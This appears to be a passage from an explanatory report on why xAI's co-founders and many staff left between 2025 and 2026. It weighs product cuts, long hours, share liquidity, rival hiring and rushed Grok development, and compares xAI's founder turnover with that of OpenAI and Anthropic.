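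A researcher who had joined xAI to build a leading model could reasonably take the new name as a hint to look for work elsewhere. Musk could argue that he was only being honest about a problem his engineers already knew about, and the rent does pay for more research. He renamed the chat months after the last co-founder had left, so the new name cannot explain why any of the co-founders left. But it does show that the frustration people reported in 2025 had not gone away.

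The cuts to the Grok Imagine team that November fit the same commercial pattern. Accounts differ on how many of its 60 or so members lost their jobs. iXBT's *SpaceX уволила 60 разработчиков Grok Imagine, оставив ИИ-генератор почти без команды*, a Russian report based on The Information, says that a small group stayed to maintain the product while the company moved its resources to coding tools and AI agents. Businesses can more easily put a price on software that saves programmers' time than on a video generator. OpenAI had made a similar choice in March, when it announced that it would stop work on its video generator, Sora.

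Vahid Kazemi, an audio engineer, found it boring that all laboratories were building the same thing. He wrote that there was "room for more creativity" and that he was starting something new. His objection applies to OpenAI and Anthropic as much as to xAI, which explains why he did not join a competitor. He might have left any large laboratory for the same reason.

Other departing staff wanted more autonomy and smaller teams, according to Geo News, and Tony Wu praised small teams in his farewell. The co-founders' later careers support this, since five of the eleven (Szegedy, Babuschkin, Zhang, Dai and Kroiss) started new companies, while only Kosic is publicly reported to have joined a large rival.

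Failure to compete is a less convincing explanation for departures in the summer of 2025. Babuschkin left five weeks after xAI claimed the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, when the company could plausibly say it had caught up.

### Long hours

Kazemi is also the best source, among those named, on xAI's working conditions, because he complained openly about his twelve-hour days. Yang, Pohlen and Mike Liberatore had mentioned or hinted at exhausting work.

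Some managers seem to have been proud of the long hours. In December 2025, *xAI employee works 36 hours without sleep, higher-ups mock work-life balance* (Saha, 2025) reported on a public exchange on X about one employee's long shift, in which Musk joined the laughter. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that researchers were still leaving because of burnout from Musk's "extremely hardcore" demands. In May 2026, The Information also named the extreme work culture as a reason for the exits that followed the takeover, according to the Spanish-language summary *Elon Musk enfrentaría una fuga de talentos tras fusionar SpaceX y xAI* (Infobae, 2026).

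Long hours were common at Musk's companies, and most people who joined xAI must have expected them. Exhaustion builds up, though, and someone who accepts three years of it to launch a company may not accept a fourth. This is a good explanation for why people wanted to leave at some point, but it does not explain why seven co-founders left within eight weeks of the takeover.

### Money and better offers

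The takeover may explain that. Shares in a private company are often hard to sell, so a researcher can own valuable shares and still be unable to pay for a new venture. Infobae reported that SpaceX regularly lets its employees sell their shares, and that several people left xAI to take advantage of this.

Kenh14's *Elon Musk liên tiếp đón "hung tin"*, a Vietnamese summary of a TechCrunch article, argues that it was a very good time to leave for a senior researcher who had always wanted to run a company. Everyone who held xAI shares could expect a windfall from the takeover and the planned share offering, and investors were keen to fund AI startups.

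Zhang fits this explanation well, since he put $100 million of his own money into Epochal. Babuschkin's reported plan to put up to $100 million into River AI also fits, although he left xAI long before the takeover. Neither man has said where the money came from.

Someone who cared only about money might have waited until SpaceX first sold shares to the public in June 2026. People who left in February or March may have given up shares they had not yet earned, just before those shares became easy to sell. But after nearly three years, the founders had probably earned a large part of their shares, and a few more months at xAI might not have seemed worth it. Money made it easier for people to leave, but they still needed another reason to want to leave.

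Some people left for jobs at rival companies. At least eleven people from xAI joined Meta between the takeover and mid-May 2026, and seven joined Thinking Machines, the laboratory run by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. Together they make up about a third of the 50 or so researchers and engineers in The Information's count. OpenAI had earlier hired Kosic and Liberatore. Fortune (2024) presented Kosic's return as part of the feud between the two companies.

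Rivals did not necessarily lure away everyone who joined them, since the count includes people whom xAI laid off or fired, some of whom may have started looking for work only afterwards. The company lost staff from central teams, including those for coding, voice and the infrastructure behind new models. The pretraining team also shrank and lost its leader, Juntang Zhuang. Those who stayed had more work and fewer experienced colleagues, which probably made the next job offer more attractive.

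### How unusual is it to lose every founder?

Turnover is high throughout the AI industry, but Nolan called the scale of xAI's exits unusual when only half the founding team had left. The table compares xAI with two competitors and includes the chief executives among the founders.

| Company | Founded | Founders | Still there | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2015 | 11 | 3 | August 2024 |
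| Anthropic | 2021 | 7 | 7 | 2025 |
| xAI | March 2023 | 12 | 1 | March 2026 |

OpenAI took almost nine years to lose eight founders, while xAI lost eleven in three years. The difference is smaller when the companies are compared at the same age, because OpenAI had lost about half of its founders, including Musk, by the end of its third year. It is normal for a company to lose some founders early, but unusual to lose all of them except the owner.

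A count of departures does not distinguish between people's reasons for leaving, and OpenAI's founders left for many different ones. Andrej Karpathy went to Tesla to work for Musk, while John Schulman moved to Anthropic in 2024 to concentrate on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Schulman, whose farewell resembles Babuschkin's, added that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving.

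Anthropic's record is just as hard to interpret. Its founders had left OpenAI together, so they already knew one another and agreed about a great deal. They could have stayed because Anthropic has a stronger reputation for safety than xAI, because it sells far more, or because no single owner could remove them. Only xAI was taken over by its owner's rocket company, and a comparison of three companies cannot separate the effect of that takeover from the effects of their other differences.

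### Where the reasons mix

Many people probably had more than one reason to leave, and some of these reasons are hard to tell apart. For example, a source told The Information that Musk had set unrealistic deadlines for training models and that staff took shortcuts in developing Grok as a result. Engineers who have six weeks to do ten weeks of work will sleep less and test less. If one of them resigns and says the pace was impossible, the complaint could be about the engineer's health, the quality of the product or the danger to users.

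CzechCrunch comes closest to linking the two complaints. It reports that xAI developed Grok so quickly that some engineers warned about safety risks and poorly tested features, and that the haste led some people to leave. It does not name those engineers. It names two xAI executives, the lawyer Robert Keele and the finance chief Liberatore, but neither is reported to have complained about testing. Keele announced his exit with a complaint about workload, an AI-generated video of a desperate lawyer shovelling hot coals into a furnace.

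Dismissals can also be related to safety, which is the issue in Kim's case. A reorganisation would be a convenient time to remove someone who kept raising objections, but no report shows that Musk's fixers did this.

Ba, the head of safety, left amid demands for better performance and may have been resisting them. But Kim accuses Ba of preferring an unsafe model to a weak one. If that is true, the dispute was more likely about how to make Grok stronger, or how fast.

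Musk treats competition and safety as closely connected. In the August talk to Cursor's staff, he reportedly said that AI models were sure to become too advanced for people to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to "build the technology before other companies did". Employees who accepted this argument could see long hours and early releases as a contribution to safety, while others could object to them as dangerous, exhausting or a bad way to build software.
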